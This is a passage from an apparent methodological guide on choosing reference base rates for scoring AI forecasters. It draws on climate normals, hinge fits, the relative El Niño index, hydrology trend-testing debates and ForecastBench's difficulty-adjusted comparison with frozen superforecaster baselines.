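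Livezey and Timofeyeva (2008), in *The First Decade of Long-Lead U.S. Seasonal Forecasts*, examined ten years of official US forecasts, starting in December 1994, made up to a year ahead. Skill hardly varied with lead time, except in cold seasons with a strong El Niño or La Niña (the warm and cool phases of the tropical Pacific). Knowledge of the current ocean and atmosphere should help less at longer lead times, while a slow warming trend helps about as much at twelve months as at one. The researchers concluded that the skill common to all lead times came from long-term trends, almost entirely due to climate change, and that practically all the rest came from winter forecasts during strong El Niño and La Niña episodes.

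An evaluator of AI forecasters could make the same plot of skill against lead time. If skill stays flat, that would be a reason to check whether the reference period is too old. But skill can also decline when the reference period is old. IRI's skill for tropical temperature fell from 0.174 at a lead time of half a month to 0.094 at three and a half months, even though much of that skill came from warming. Barnston and colleagues explain that some of the models assumed fixed, outdated greenhouse gas levels, so they lost the warming signal after a few months.

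### Thirty-year normals

The usual climate reference is the *climate normal*, an official average over a fixed span. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) chose 30 years as a compromise, because a shorter average contains more chance variation and a longer one includes more data from a climate that has since changed. The main problem, according to Arguez and Vose in *The Definition of the Standard WMO Climate Normal*, is that weather services calculate normals from the past but people often use them to describe the future.

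The WMO's older standard called for new normals only every 30 years. Many weather services recomputed theirs every ten, which is now the WMO's interval as well. Normals updated every ten years still lag behind the climate. The US normals for 1971–2000 came out around 2003 and were due to be replaced about a decade later. Their period was centered on the end of 1985, about 17 years before they came out and 27 years before their replacement was due. Updating every ten years also makes the reference jump. Climate Central reports that, averaged across the contiguous United States, every season was 0.4 to 0.7 °F warmer in the 1991–2020 normals than in those for 1981–2010.

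Livezey, Vinnikov and colleagues (2007), in *Estimation and Extrapolation of Climate Normals and Climatic Trends*, calculated when a trend makes a 30-year average a poor estimate of the current normal. They model a temperature record as a straight-line trend plus year-to-year noise with standard deviation σ, and they accept an estimate if its expected squared error is below 0.25σ². If the trend is 0.3σ per decade and the noise is independent from year to year, a 30-year average has an error of 0.22σ² in its final year and 0.57σ² ten years later. At 0.5σ per decade, which they consider plausible for winters in parts of the western United States, the errors are 0.56σ² and 1.53σ². With no trend, the error is only 0.03σ² at either time. Using a fixed 30-year reference therefore means assuming that the climate will change slowly compared with its noise for as long as the normal is in use.

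### How long should the window be?

The obvious remedy is a trailing average over a shorter window. The best window length depends on the size of the trend and of the noise.

Let the base rate rise by $b$ each month. An evaluator estimates next month's rate by averaging the observed rates of the last $n$ months. The latest of these is one month behind the target and the oldest is $n$ months behind, so they are $(n+1)/2$ months behind on average. The estimate is therefore too low by $b(n+1)/2$. If each month's observed rate has independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, their average has variance $\sigma^2/n$. The expected squared error of the estimate is

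$$E(n) = \left(\frac{b(n+1)}{2}\right)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

A longer window increases the first term and reduces the second. The minimum is where the derivative is zero:

$$\frac{b^2(n+1)}{2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n^2} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n^2(n+1) = \frac{2\sigma^2}{b^2}$$

Livezey and colleagues' error formula gives the same condition for a forecast one step ahead with independent noise.

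Take a benchmark with 30 independent questions a month, a base rate near 10%, and a rise of one percentage point a month. The noise variance of a monthly rate is 0.1 × 0.9/30 = 0.003, so $n^2(n+1)$ = 2 × 0.003/0.01² = 60, and $n$ is about 3.6 months. In squared percentage points, the errors are:

| Months in window | Squared bias | Variance | Total | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
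| 1 | 1.0 | 30.0 | 31.0 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 15.0 | 17.3 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 7.5 | 13.8 | 3.7 |
| 6 | 12.3 | 5.0 | 17.3 | 4.2 |
| 9 | 25.0 | 3.3 | 28.3 | 5.3 |

The table stops at nine months because the trend would put the base rate at zero ten months before the target. The variances are slightly too high because the noise was smaller when the base rate was lower.

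Updating the reference rate matters much more than finding the best averaging period. Any period from two to six months is nearly as good as the optimum. A forecaster that always predicts the current true rate would get a skill score of about 0.015 against the four-month average and 0.019 against the two-month or six-month average. If the rise continued for 20 months and the evaluator kept the original 10% as the reference, that forecaster would score 0.16.

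Late outcomes make the problem worse. Suppose the newest usable results are four months behind the target instead of one, as can happen when questions resolve slowly. The average lag grows by three months, the best window shrinks to about 2.5 months, and the squared error rises from about 14 to 35 squared points. A shorter window is better because the delay adds so much bias.

The formula also needs a value for the slope $b$, which is hard to measure. A straight line fitted to nine months of these data would have a standard error of about 0.7 points a month on its slope, so a true rise of one point a month would be hard to distinguish from chance. This is one reason to doubt trends fitted to short records. A rough estimate of $b$ is still good enough for choosing a window, because the best length is roughly proportional to $b^{-2/3}$. Halving $b$ lengthens the best window by a factor of only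 about 1.6.

### Optimal climate normals

Forecasters at the Climate Prediction Center had been using short windows for years. Huang, van den Dool and Barnston described the method, *optimal climate normals*, in 1996. For each candidate length, the forecaster averages that many years, compares the average with the value one year later, and repeats this across the historical record. The forecaster then uses the length whose averages best matched the later values. The method does not require estimating the trend, but it assumes that the window length that worked in the past will continue to work.

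The center settled on 10 years for temperature and 15 for precipitation. Livezey and colleagues later derived the best lengths from theory. These are their results for estimating the normal in the final year of the window, with independent noise:

| Trend per decade | Best window (years) | Squared error | Squared error of a 30-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 27.5 | 0.05σ² | 0.05σ² |
| 0.2σ | 17.4 | 0.08σ² | 0.12σ² |
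| 0.3σ | 13.4 | 0.11σ² | 0.22σ² |
| 0.5σ | 9.6 | 0.15σ² | 0.56σ² |
| 1.0σ | 6.2 | 0.23σ² | 2.14σ² |

The table implies that one fixed window can't suit every place and season. Livezey and colleagues advise against a fixed window length unless the best length hardly varies across a user's applications. The same advice applies to a benchmark that mixes elections, company earnings and drug approvals, because their base rates may move at different speeds.

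When the trend is strong and the lead time is long, even the best averaging window leaves too much error. With a trend of 0.5σ per decade, the best average for predicting the normal ten years ahead covers only 5.7 years and has a squared error of 0.56σ², more than twice the acceptable limit. Any trailing average lags behind a rising rate, and removing that lag requires modeling the rise.

### The hinge fit

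A straight line fitted to the last 30 years has no such lag if the trend is linear. But its slope is sensitive to unusual years near either end of the period. Livezey and colleagues give the example of the winters of 1976/77 and 1977/78, which were unusually warm in the western United States and brought record cold to the east. A line that starts in those winters tends to understate later warming in the west and overstate it in the east.

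Their answer is the *hinge fit*, which uses older data to pin down where the slope begins:

1. Assume that the normal was constant from 1940 to 1975, because large-scale temperatures changed little over that time.
2. Assume that it has changed in a straight line since 1975, starting from the constant value, so that the two pieces join.
3. Choose the constant and the slope together by least squares, so that the squared distances between the fitted line and the observations are as small as possible.
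4. Read off the line's value in the current year, or extend the line to a future one.

The 35 earlier years don't directly affect the slope, but they set the height at which it starts. Livezey and colleagues tested the hinge on simulated records whose true normal had this shape, running 2,500 simulations for each level of correlation between one year's noise and the next. The hinge had a smaller error than a straight line fitted to the last 30 years at every lead from zero to ten years.

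They also calculated how many years ahead each method's error stays below the 0.25σ² limit. With independent noise, this is 14 years for the hinge, 7 for the straight line, and, with a trend of 0.3σ per decade, 8 for the optimal average. When the correlation between successive years' noise is 0.3, it falls to 4 years for the hinge and 5 for the average. Correlated noise can look like a trend, so it adds more error to a method that extends trends.

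The hinge had already been useful to forecasters. After the El Niño winter of 1997/98, the Climate Prediction Center attributed the cold bias of its forecast for the western United States entirely to its failure to account for warming. It used hinge fits for the next two winters. For early 2000, its forecasters fitted hinges to past temperatures, extended them by one year, and added the departures from the hinge seen in earlier La Niña winters. The resulting map closely resembled the temperatures that followed, while a map that ignored the trend did not.

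The hinge depends on knowing when the change began. Climate scientists chose 1975 using many studies and model simulations of global temperature, and Livezey and colleagues found that small changes in the date hardly affected the slope. An evaluator of fraud monitors seldom has such outside evidence. If the evaluator picks the date from the bend in the same short record, the extra data will support the estimate less than they appear to.

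### Which method worked best on new data

*Performance of Alternative "Normals" for Tracking Climate Changes* (Wilks and Livezey, 2013) compared eleven alternatives with a 30-year average updated every year. The comparison used US temperatures for 2006–12, which the methods had not used. A simple average of the latest 15 years was the best single method overall. Hinges with the bend fixed at 1975 did well in spring and summer. A hybrid that used a hinge where the fitted relation was strong and the 15-year average elsewhere balanced squared error and bias well.

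This is less favorable to the hinge than the 2007 simulations, in which the true trend had exactly the shape the method assumes. Seven years in one country is a small test, since neighboring stations share the same warm and cold years, but it's better evidence than a simulation built on the method's own assumption. The Climate Prediction Center acted on this research and lengthened its temperature window from 10 to 15 years. A note in its records from April 2013 describes the change and cites Wilks.

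Wilks and Livezey also found that these methods work better with *homogenized* records, which scientists have corrected for artificial changes such as a station's move to a new site. AI evaluators have a similar problem when a benchmark's question writers change their habits, or when a company revises its definition of fraud. The recorded base rate then changes even if nothing in the world has, and a short window will track the artificial change as closely as a real one.

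An incorrect trend can also do harm. *Prediction Challenges From Errors in Tropical Pacific Sea Surface Temperature Trends* (2022) examined eight climate models whose predictions warmed parts of the tropical Pacific faster than observations did between 1982 and 2020. The excess warming was strongly correlated with an increase in El Niño false alarms. Yet in models that started out too cold, squared errors shrank over time because the excess warming increasingly offset the cold bias. Someone looking only at those errors would have thought the models were improving.

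### When a longer window wins

A short window is worthwhile only if the trend is large compared with the noise. If the benchmark's base rate rises by 0.1 points a month instead of 1, the best window is about 18 months. With no trend at all, the longest available record is best. The choice of window hardly matters for weak trends, as the first row of Livezey and colleagues' results shows. *Climatic Normals as Predictors, 4* likewise found that averages were about equally accurate overall whether they covered the preceding 10 years, 40 years or any period in between.

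Small samples also favor longer windows. Questions that depend on the same event, such as an election, may contain much less information than their number suggests. If thirty questions are worth only ten independent ones, the noise variance triples and the best window grows from 3.6 to 5.3 months. Rare events also need more data. With 30 independent questions a month, the best window is about six months for a 10% base rate that grows by 0.5 points a month, and about 13 or 14 months for a 1% rate with the same proportional growth, 0.05 points a month.

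Temporary swings are another reason to use a longer reference period. One argument for 30-year normals is that they average out El Niño and most other variations that last from a few years to a decade. With a three-year average, an evaluator could mistake one long La Niña for a new climate. Seasonal cycles cause a similar problem within a year. A four-month average of flu rates is too low as winter begins and too high in spring, so an evaluator should use whole years or compare each month with the same month in earlier years. The derivation assumes a steady trend, but in a cycle the rate a few months ago can predict the current rate less well than the rate a year ago.

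### El Niño in a warming ocean

NOAA had to choose a reference period for an alarm as well as for a forecast score. Its traditional measure of El Niño, the Oceanic Niño Index, is a three-month average of sea surface temperature in a region of the central Pacific, minus the 30-year average for the same time of year. Values above +0.5 °C indicate El Niño and values below −0.5 °C indicate La Niña. A period counts as a historical event only if the index stays past one of these thresholds for at least five consecutive overlapping three-month seasons.

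Because the ocean is warming, whether a period is labelled El Niño or La Niña depends on which 30 years are used as the base period. L'Heureux, Tippett and colleagues (2024), in *A Relative Sea Surface Temperature Index for Classifying ENSO Events*, reclassified the record from 1950 to 2022 using several base periods. With 1931–60 as the base, there were more and longer El Niños and fewer La Niñas. A base of 1991–2020 had the opposite effect.

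NOAA's first remedy was to move the base period forward every five years and compare older events with an average centered on their own time. A centered average can't yet be computed for recent years because it needs future data, so NOAA uses the latest available 30 years and revises the last 15 years of the index as new data arrive. This works tolerably for past events, but the current reading still depends on a lagging base. During the weak La Niña of 2016/17, the base was 1986–2015, which made the ocean look warmer relative to normal than a centered average would have. NOAA declared a La Niña but Australia's Bureau of Meteorology did not, and L'Heureux and colleagues note that the humanitarian response may have been smaller as a result.

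The revisions can also reclassify past events. According to *A Historical El Niño (2019-2020) Created by a Climatology Update* (2026), on the weather blog Gujarat Weather, a move to a 1996–2025 base in January 2026 turned the winter of 2019–20 into an El Niño. If an AI forecaster had predicted whether that winter would be an El Niño, its score could change years after it answered.

The newer remedy avoids most of the dependence on a base period by comparing places. Van Oldenborgh and colleagues (2021), in *Defining El Niño indices in a warming climate*, proposed subtracting the temperature anomaly of the whole tropical ocean, from 20°S to 20°N. An anomaly is a departure from the long-term average. If the entire tropics have warmed by 0.4 °C since the base period, that warming affects both terms and largely cancels. L'Heureux and colleagues simplified the final step, which rescales the difference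 so that the old thresholds still make sense:

$$\text{relative index} = (O - T)\times\frac{\text{sd}(O)}{\text{sd}(O-T)}$$

Here $O$ is the traditional index, $T$ is the average tropical anomaly, and sd is the standard deviation over the historical record, calculated separately for each time of year. With this index, the list of past El Niños and La Niñas barely changes whichever 30 years serve as the base.

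The relative index is also preferable for a physical reason. Tropical rain clouds form more readily where the sea is warmer than elsewhere in the tropics, so uniform warming has less effect on where it rains. The relative index accounts for about 5 to 10 percentage points more of the variation in seasonal rainfall in parts of the southern United States and eastern Australia.

The relative index is somewhat harder to predict. For target months in the first half of the year, correlations between forecasts and observations were about 0.1 to 0.3 lower than for the traditional index. In the second half they were about the same. Much of the loss occurs because the rest of the tropics warms predictably a few months after an El Niño peaks, and the subtraction removes that predictable warming. False skill from long-term warming does not explain the whole loss, since L'Heureux and colleagues found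 that removing a linear trend from the traditional forecasts slightly increased their skill.

The relative index became the official US index for monitoring and predicting El Niño on February 1, 2026, according to the National Weather Service's *Public Information Statement 26-05* (2026). The Climate Prediction Center said it would continue to publish the traditional series. Its *CPC adopts Relative Oceanic Niño Index (RONI)* (2026) gave the lagging 30-year average as the reason for the switch. *El Niño and La Niña Years and Intensities* shows that the relative index was still in use in October 2026, with a newer ocean temperature dataset. Australia and New Zealand adopted it before the United States, according to PreventionWeb.

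On April 28, 2026, the private forecaster Climate Impact Company reported in *Relative Vs. Historical Nino34 SSTA Forecast for 2026* that the traditional weekly readings had passed the El Niño threshold in every monitored region of the Pacific, while the relative index was still neutral. The choice of index would therefore have determined whether an El Niño alarm went off.

Evaluators of AI monitors could borrow the idea of the relative El Niño index when they have a suitable comparison group. A bank could subtract the monthly fraud rate across all banks from its own, which would remove the effect of a nationwide wave of fraud without the need to choose a reference period. The result would show whether the bank's fraud is unusual for the month, but not how much fraud to expect. L'Heureux and colleagues likewise say that the relative index is better for identifying El Niño, but that forecasts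 of seasonal temperature and rainfall have to include the background warming.

The subtraction also assumes that the background affects the target and the comparison group about equally. If the central Pacific starts warming at a very different rate from the rest of the tropics, the relative index will develop its own trend. L'Heureux and colleagues warn that scientists would then have to re-evaluate the index.

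## When to model a trend and when to assume none

Short windows and hinge fits improve a reference forecast only if the base rate has a trend. Hydrologists have argued for years about how to tell a real trend from chance, because a dam or flood wall must withstand floods that may come decades after engineers choose its height.

### The 100-year flood

A river has a 1% chance of exceeding its 100-year flood in any one year. If years are independent, the average wait for such a flood is 100 years, but the chance of at least one within 40 years is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%.

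Few rivers have records long enough to count such floods directly. Engineers therefore take the highest flow in each year and fit a distribution for maxima, usually the generalized extreme-value distribution:

$$P(\text{annual maximum} \le x) = \exp\left\{-\left[1+\xi\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}$$

The location $\mu$ sets where the distribution lies, the scale $\sigma$ sets its spread, and the shape $\xi$ sets how quickly extreme floods become rare. Engineers have long assumed that such distributions are stationary (Slater, Anderson and colleagues, 2021, *Nonstationary weather and water extremes*). The simplest way to drop that assumption is to let the location change linearly over time, $\mu_t = \mu_0 + \mu_1 t$, and keep the other two parameters fixed.

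Suppose $\mu$ starts at 100 cubic meters per second and rises by 0.5 a year, with $\sigma = 20$. As $\xi$ approaches zero, the formula becomes $\exp(-e^{-(x-\mu_t)/\sigma})$, and the 100-year flood at the start is 192 cubic meters per second. The chance of exceeding that flow then grows:

| Year | Location | Chance of exceeding 192 that year | One year in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.0% | 100 |
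| 20 | 110 | 1.6% | 61 |
| 40 | 120 | 2.7% | 37 |

A 20% rise in the location parameter makes the old 100-year flood almost three times as likely. The chance of at least one such flood within the 40 years rises from 33% to 50%. The phrase "100-year flood" also becomes ambiguous, because the yearly chance at the start is still one in 100, but the average wait from then on is only 42 years if the rise continues. Serinaldi, Kilsby and Lombardo (2018), in *Untenable nonstationarity*, complain that hydrologists often confuse the yearly chance, which varies with time, with the return period, which does not.

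For yes/no events on an AI benchmark, the equivalent model makes the log-odds of the base rate linear in time, $\log\frac{q_t}{1-q_t} = a + bt$, which keeps the rate between 0 and 1. An evaluator would use the extreme-value version only for peaks, such as each month's highest daily count of attacks on a chatbot. Two years of logs contain only 24 such peaks, so a fit with three or four parameters would be very uncertain.

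### The dispute over stationarity

Water engineers traditionally assumed that rivers "fluctuate within an unchanging envelope of variability" (Milly, Betancourt and colleagues, 2008). *Stationarity is dead*, the paper that describes this assumption, argued that climate change had made it untenable. Warming changes how much water the air can hold, how hard it rains and how much snow builds up, so old flow records may no longer describe the risk. The world was spending over half a trillion dollars a year on water infrastructure planned under the old assumption.

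Critics replied that a stationary process can produce long rises and falls. In a process with *long-term persistence*, even values far apart in time are correlated, so a river can have wet decades and dry decades although the distribution of its flow never changes. Cohn and Lins (2005), in *Nature's style*, simulated trendless series of 100 to 2,000 values and applied several trend tests, each meant to give false positives 5% of the time. With persistence of a strength seen in many natural records, an ordinary least-squares test found a significant trend about half the time. With slightly stronger persistence, a test that allowed only for short-term correlation gave false positives about 25% of the time. Longer series hardly reduced these errors. A test designed for long-term persistence kept its false positive rate close to 5% and lost little ability to detect real trends in series without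 persistence.

Cohn and Lins then applied the tests to northern hemisphere temperatures from 1856 to 2002. Every test estimated a warming trend of about 0.005 °C a year, but the p-values differed greatly. The p-value is the chance of a trend at least that large if there were none. It was about 10⁻²⁷ when the test assumed independent noise and 0.07 when it allowed for short-term and long-term persistence. They concluded that the warming might be natural. That was too much to infer from a temperature record alone, because the case for human-caused warming also rests on the physics of greenhouse gases.

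Serinaldi and colleagues demonstrate the problem with two artificial series, plotted to look like annual flows of two Italian rivers from 1916 to 2015. Both appear to change abruptly around 1974–75, and five versions of a standard test, four of which allow for correlation, detect a change in both. One series is independent noise with a real step added, while the other is part of a 2,000-value stationary series with strong persistence. A hundred values were too few to measure that persistence accurately. The estimated Hurst parameter, which is 0.5 for independent values, was 0.66, but the true value was 0.8.

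AI evaluators face the same difficulty with much shorter records. A war or a wave of scams can keep a base rate high for months and then end. Recognizing long-term persistence reliably takes thousands of observations, according to work that Serinaldi and colleagues cite. An evaluator can get that many by counting daily, but three years of daily counts may still contain only two or three periods when the rate stayed high.

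### The Mann–Kendall test

Hydrologists most often look for trends with the Mann–Kendall test, which uses only the order of the values. It compares every pair of observations and adds 1 if the later one is higher, subtracts 1 if it is lower, and adds nothing for a tie:

$$S = \sum_{i<j}\text{sgn}(x_j-x_i)$$

If the $n$ observations are independent, with no trend and no ties, $S$ has mean zero and variance $n(n-1)(2n+5)/18$. For example, in eight quarterly base rates of 8, 10, 9, 12, 11, 14, 13 and 15%, 25 of the 28 pairs rise and 3 fall, so $S$ is 25 − 3 = 22, and the formula gives a standard deviation of 8.1. The usual correction moves $S$ one unit towards zero, which gives 21/8.1, or 2.6 standard deviations, and a p-value of about 0.009.

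The formula for the variance is wrong when neighboring values are correlated. High quarters then tend to follow high quarters, so the series moves in one direction for a while. $S$ still averages zero over many trendless series, but it is more often far from zero. In a long series where neighbors have correlation $\rho$ and the correlation decays exponentially, the variance of $S$ grows by a factor of roughly $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$. At $\rho = 0.3$ the factor is 1.86, which raises a nominal 5% false-positive rate to 15%.

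Kulkarni and von Storch (1995), in *Monte Carlo experiments on the effect of serial correlation*, also found in simulations that even moderate correlation produced too many false trends. In *Re-evaluation of the Power of the Mann-Kendall Test for Detecting Monotonic Trends*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2020) measured a false-positive rate of about 15% in simulated series with a correlation of 0.3. At 0.9, the variance of the standardized statistic was 13.2 instead of 1, which implies that the test would find a significant trend in about 59% of series that have none.

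Kulkarni and von Storch proposed "prewhitening", in which the analyst multiplies each value by the estimated correlation and subtracts the result from the next value. In *The influence of autocorrelation on the ability to detect trend*, Yue, Pilon and colleagues (2002) confirmed that this brings the false-positive rate back to about 5% when the correlation is only short-term. But prewhitening also removes part of any real trend, and a real trend makes the correlation look stronger than it is, so they recommended removing the estimated trend before measuring the correlation. Serinaldi and colleagues say this popular fix is flawed because it does not correct the inflated variance and can make it worse.

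Correlation isn't always a serious problem. *On the role of serial correlation and field significance* examined how often extreme rain fell at 1,087 gauges with 100 years of daily data, and found that allowing for correlation made little difference to the trend tests. Monthly counts of fraud or "yes" answers are also event counts, so they might behave the same way. But benchmark questions often depend on a shared event, which would create correlation between months if the event lasts. The safest approach, which Serinaldi and colleagues recommend for any such test, is to run it on simulated trendless data before trusting it. An evaluator could give the simulated data the same length and correlation as the benchmark's record.

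Real trends are also hard to detect in short records. Suppose a benchmark has 30 independent questions a month for two years and a base rate near 10%. The rate would have to rise by about 0.45 percentage points a month, for example from 5% to 15% over the two years, for an ordinary straight-line test to have an 80% chance of detecting the trend. Testing many categories adds the risk of false trends. An evaluator who tests 20 question categories separately at the 5% level should expect about one false trend if no category has a real one.

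### The price of an extra parameter

Even a real trend may not be worth modeling. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014), in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards*, accept that a correct nonstationary model reduces bias, but point out that its extra parameters make the estimates more variable. Analysts should check whether the reduction in bias outweighs the added variability.

For a straight-line trend, the comparison has a simple answer. Suppose an evaluator has $n$ monthly base rates with independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the true rate rises by $b$ a month. The target month is $D$ months after the middle of the record. Using the overall average gives a squared bias of $b^2D^2$. Fitting a line removes the bias but adds a variance of $D^2$ times the squared standard error of the slope. $D$ cancels, and the line is better on average only if

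$$b^2 > \frac{12\sigma^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The right-hand side is the squared standard error of the slope, so the true slope has to be larger than the typical error in estimating it. With 30 questions a month for 12 months and a base rate near 10%, it has to exceed 0.46 percentage points a month. This calculation favors the line because it assumes that the trend stays straight until the target month. A shorter averaging window is a compromise between fitting a trend and assuming none.

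In *Stationarity is undead* (2015), Serinaldi and Kilsby also weighed this drawback for floods by revisiting three published examples: Little Sugar Creek in North Carolina, the Red River of the North, and Assunpink Creek in New Jersey. They added confidence intervals and considered uncertainty about the form of the trend. When an analyst chose the form by fitting it to the data, the nonstationary models could offer no practical gain in accuracy, and a wrong form could easily give physically inconsistent results. In such cases, they recommended keeping a stationary model that properly allows for persistence.

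Montanari and Koutsoyiannis go further and argue that a model should be nonstationary only if the analyst can say in advance how its statistics will change. They would treat unpredictable changes as additional noise. If a river's flow has standard deviation $\sigma_X$ and its mean varies randomly with standard deviation $\sigma_Z$, the combined process is stationary with standard deviation $\sqrt{\sigma_X^2+\sigma_Z^2}$. For a normally distributed flow with $\sigma_X = 20$ and $\sigma_Z = 10$, a level that the river would exceed in 1% of years if its mean were fixed has a 1.9% chance of being exceeded in any given year.

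A yes/no base rate works differently. If next quarter's rate is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, the best forecast for a single question is still 10%. But the number of events among 200 questions has a standard deviation of about 11, compared with about 4 if the rate were certainly 10%. An evaluator who cannot predict the drift should therefore leave the reference at 10% and put wider error bars on the period's scores.

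### Can anyone predict the change?

Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015), in *On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"*, conceded that extra parameters add variance and that long-term persistence makes trends hard to detect. But they had wanted to infer the trend by combining river records with climate theory, climate models and expert judgment, rather than from the records alone. They also warned against missing a real trend, since the effects of warming will grow over the decades a dam stands.

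The slope formula supports this warning. If the true slope is twice its standard error, a test at the 5% level will detect it only about half the time, yet ignoring the slope adds four times as much squared error as estimating it. Requiring significance before modeling a trend is therefore too strict when there are independent reasons to expect one.

Part of the dispute is about terminology. Milly and colleagues say that critics who recommend a stationary model with more uncertainty for the future are describing a distribution that changes, which makes it nonstationary. Serinaldi and colleagues disagree, saying that the larger variance was always there and that short records underestimated it.

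*Negligent killing of scientific concepts* (Koutsoyiannis and Montanari, 2015) suggests a compromise for changes with a known cause, such as the spread of a city across a river basin. The analyst adjusts the old observations to future conditions, then fits a stationary model to the adjusted data. An AI evaluator can do the same when the mix of questions changes. Suppose 60% of a benchmark's earnings questions and 10% of its political questions resolve "yes". If the mix moves from half of each to 20% earnings and 80% politics, the evaluator can calculate that the expected base rate falls from 35% to 20%, without estimating a trend.

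The two sides mainly disagree about whether climate projections are good enough to use. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis warn that unreliable projections can increase bias as well as variance. Milly and colleagues answer that no model is perfectly reliable, even for something as well understood as urbanization. UK practice has been cautious about modelling trends. The government report *Rapid evidence assessment of non-stationarity in sources of UK flooding* found that estimates of extreme rain, river flow, waves and storm surges all assumed stationarity, and that only average sea level was routinely treated as changing.

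For most AI benchmarks the critics have the stronger case, because there is no equivalent of climate physics for predicting how often elections will produce upsets or how fast fraud will grow. An evaluator may know that a new law or payment system is due in March, and perhaps whether it will raise or lower the base rate, but rarely by how much. That makes it hard to justify extending a fitted line far into the future. Even without a trend, recent data can still deserve more weight. If base rates tend to stay near their recent level, last month is a better guide to next month than a month five years ago.

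### Testing a model in the opposite conditions

Hydrologists can also test directly whether a model still works when conditions change. Klemeš (1986), in *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, proposed a series of tests that get harder as the model's task gets harder. For a model that has to work in a changed climate, he recommended the *differential split-sample test*, which uses a wet period and a dry period from the record. If the model is meant for a wetter future, the hydrologist fits it to the dry period and tests it on the wet one. For a drier future, the hydrologist does the reverse. An ordinary split into earlier and later years can miss a model's failure under changed conditions because both halves may contain similar weather.

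The forecaster from an earlier example, whose only evidence is a sign that appears before 75% of events and 25% of non-events, shows what the test can reveal. Suppose an evaluator fits its two probabilities in a period with one base rate, then uses them unchanged in another. These are its expected skill scores against the base rate of the test period:

| | Tested at a 10% base rate | Tested at a 30% base rate |
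|---|---|---|
| Fitted at 10% | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fitted at 30% | −0.28 | 0.22 |

The forecaster looks useful when the fitting and test periods have the same base rate. If the base rate changes between them, its skill disappears or becomes negative, even though the sign it uses is equally informative throughout. Its probabilities still reflect the old base rate, and a forecaster that updated them would avoid the loss.

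With a real AI system, the evaluator would use a quiet period to choose an alarm threshold or correct the forecast probabilities, then test the result in a busy one. A hydrologist can refit a whole river model using only dry years, but a language model has usually learned from text about both periods, and refitting the threshold doesn't remove that knowledge. Fraudsters may also change their methods during a fraud wave, so the two periods can differ in more than their base rates. And an evaluator can't use a benchmark whose rate has only ever varied between 10% and 15% to find out what would happen at 40%. Klemeš regarded his tests as modest, and held that passing them was necessary but not sufficient for a model to be adequate.

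### Seasonal benchmarks

Both sides of the dispute accept that seasonal changes are predictable, since they follow the calendar. Even the assumption that Milly and colleagues criticized allowed for a yearly cycle. A reference forecast can therefore include seasonal changes without making any claim about a long-term trend.

The hydrologists Bettina Schaefli and Hoshin Gupta argued in 2007 that it often should. The reference in the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, the overall average flow, is very easy to beat on a river with strong seasons. They suggested comparing the model with a seasonal benchmark, such as the average flow for each calendar day:

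$$\text{benchmark efficiency} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (\text{observed}_t-\text{modeled}_t)^2}{\sum_t (\text{observed}_t-\text{benchmark}_t)^2}$$

A snow-fed river might average 10 cubic meters per second for half the year and 50 for the other half, with a standard deviation of 10 around each average. The variance around the overall average of 30 is then 400 + 100 = 500. Forecasting the average for each season gives an efficiency of 1 − 100/500, or 0.80. A model with a mean squared error of 80 gets a seemingly excellent 0.84, but its efficiency is only 0.20 when the seasonal averages are the benchmark.

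An AI monitor that looks for cheating on homework would need a reference that distinguishes term time from holidays, and a fraud monitor would need one that allows for Christmas shopping. But each season comes only once a year, so with 30 independent questions a month for two years, the rate for each calendar month rests on just 60 questions. At a base rate near 10%, the standard error of each monthly rate is 3.9 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for the overall rate. The 12 monthly rates give a better reference only if the true rates typically differ from the overall rate by more than about 3.7 points. If the seasonal differences are smaller, an evaluator would do better to group the months into two or three seasons, or to estimate the cycle from a longer record of the same kind of event outside the benchmark.

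## Frozen human baselines and changing question sets

Many evaluators compare AI forecasters with people instead of a base rate. Good human forecasts are expensive, so evaluators often collect them once and reuse the score for years. This human baseline can become outdated, just as a base rate can. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports a Brier score of 0.1352 for OpenAI's o3 model, which is better than the 0.149 of a human crowd in one earlier study and worse than the 0.121 in another. The three scores come from different questions, so the comparison reflects differences in question difficulty as well as forecasting skill.

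The Forecasting Research Institute tries to correct for such differences in ForecastBench, its live benchmark. The institute still compares new AI systems with the benchmark's superforecasters, who made their forecasts in July 2024.

### One human round, many AI rounds

Every two weeks, ForecastBench gives AI systems 500 new yes/no questions. Half are "market questions" from the forecasting platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The other half are "dataset questions", which software generates from templates and regularly updated data such as stock prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) gives examples from September 2025, including a market question on whether a human will step on Mars by 2030 and a dataset question on whether Summer McIntosh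 will still hold a swimming world record a month later.

On the main leaderboard, called the Tournament, systems may use search and other tools. Their prompts include the market price from about ten days before the forecasts are due.

The superforecasters took part in one round, on July 21, 2024. There were 39 of them, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum analysis of the benchmark's code and data. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions and 521 of their dataset questions had resolved. Each type makes up half of the overall score, so one market question counts about nine times as much as one dataset question.

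As in any live test, AI systems released later answer different questions. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, answered none of the questions the superforecasters did. Bastani and colleagues say its standing relative to them is "fully extrapolated through intermediate models", meaning models that share questions with GPT-4.5 or with the superforecasters. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) avoids the extrapolation by testing a newer system on the July 2024 questions, but this is a backtest, so the system might have had access to the answers.

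### How the difficulty adjustment works

ForecastBench first ranked everyone by ordinary Brier score. When forecasters no longer shared the same questions, the institute switched to a difficulty-adjusted score. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes it in this form:

$$\text{adjusted score}_i = BS_i - \gamma_i + \bar\gamma$$

Here $BS_i$ is the forecaster's squared error on question $i$, and $\gamma_i$ is the question's estimated difficulty. The average difficulty $\bar\gamma$ is the same for every forecaster, and adding it back makes the result look like an ordinary Brier score.

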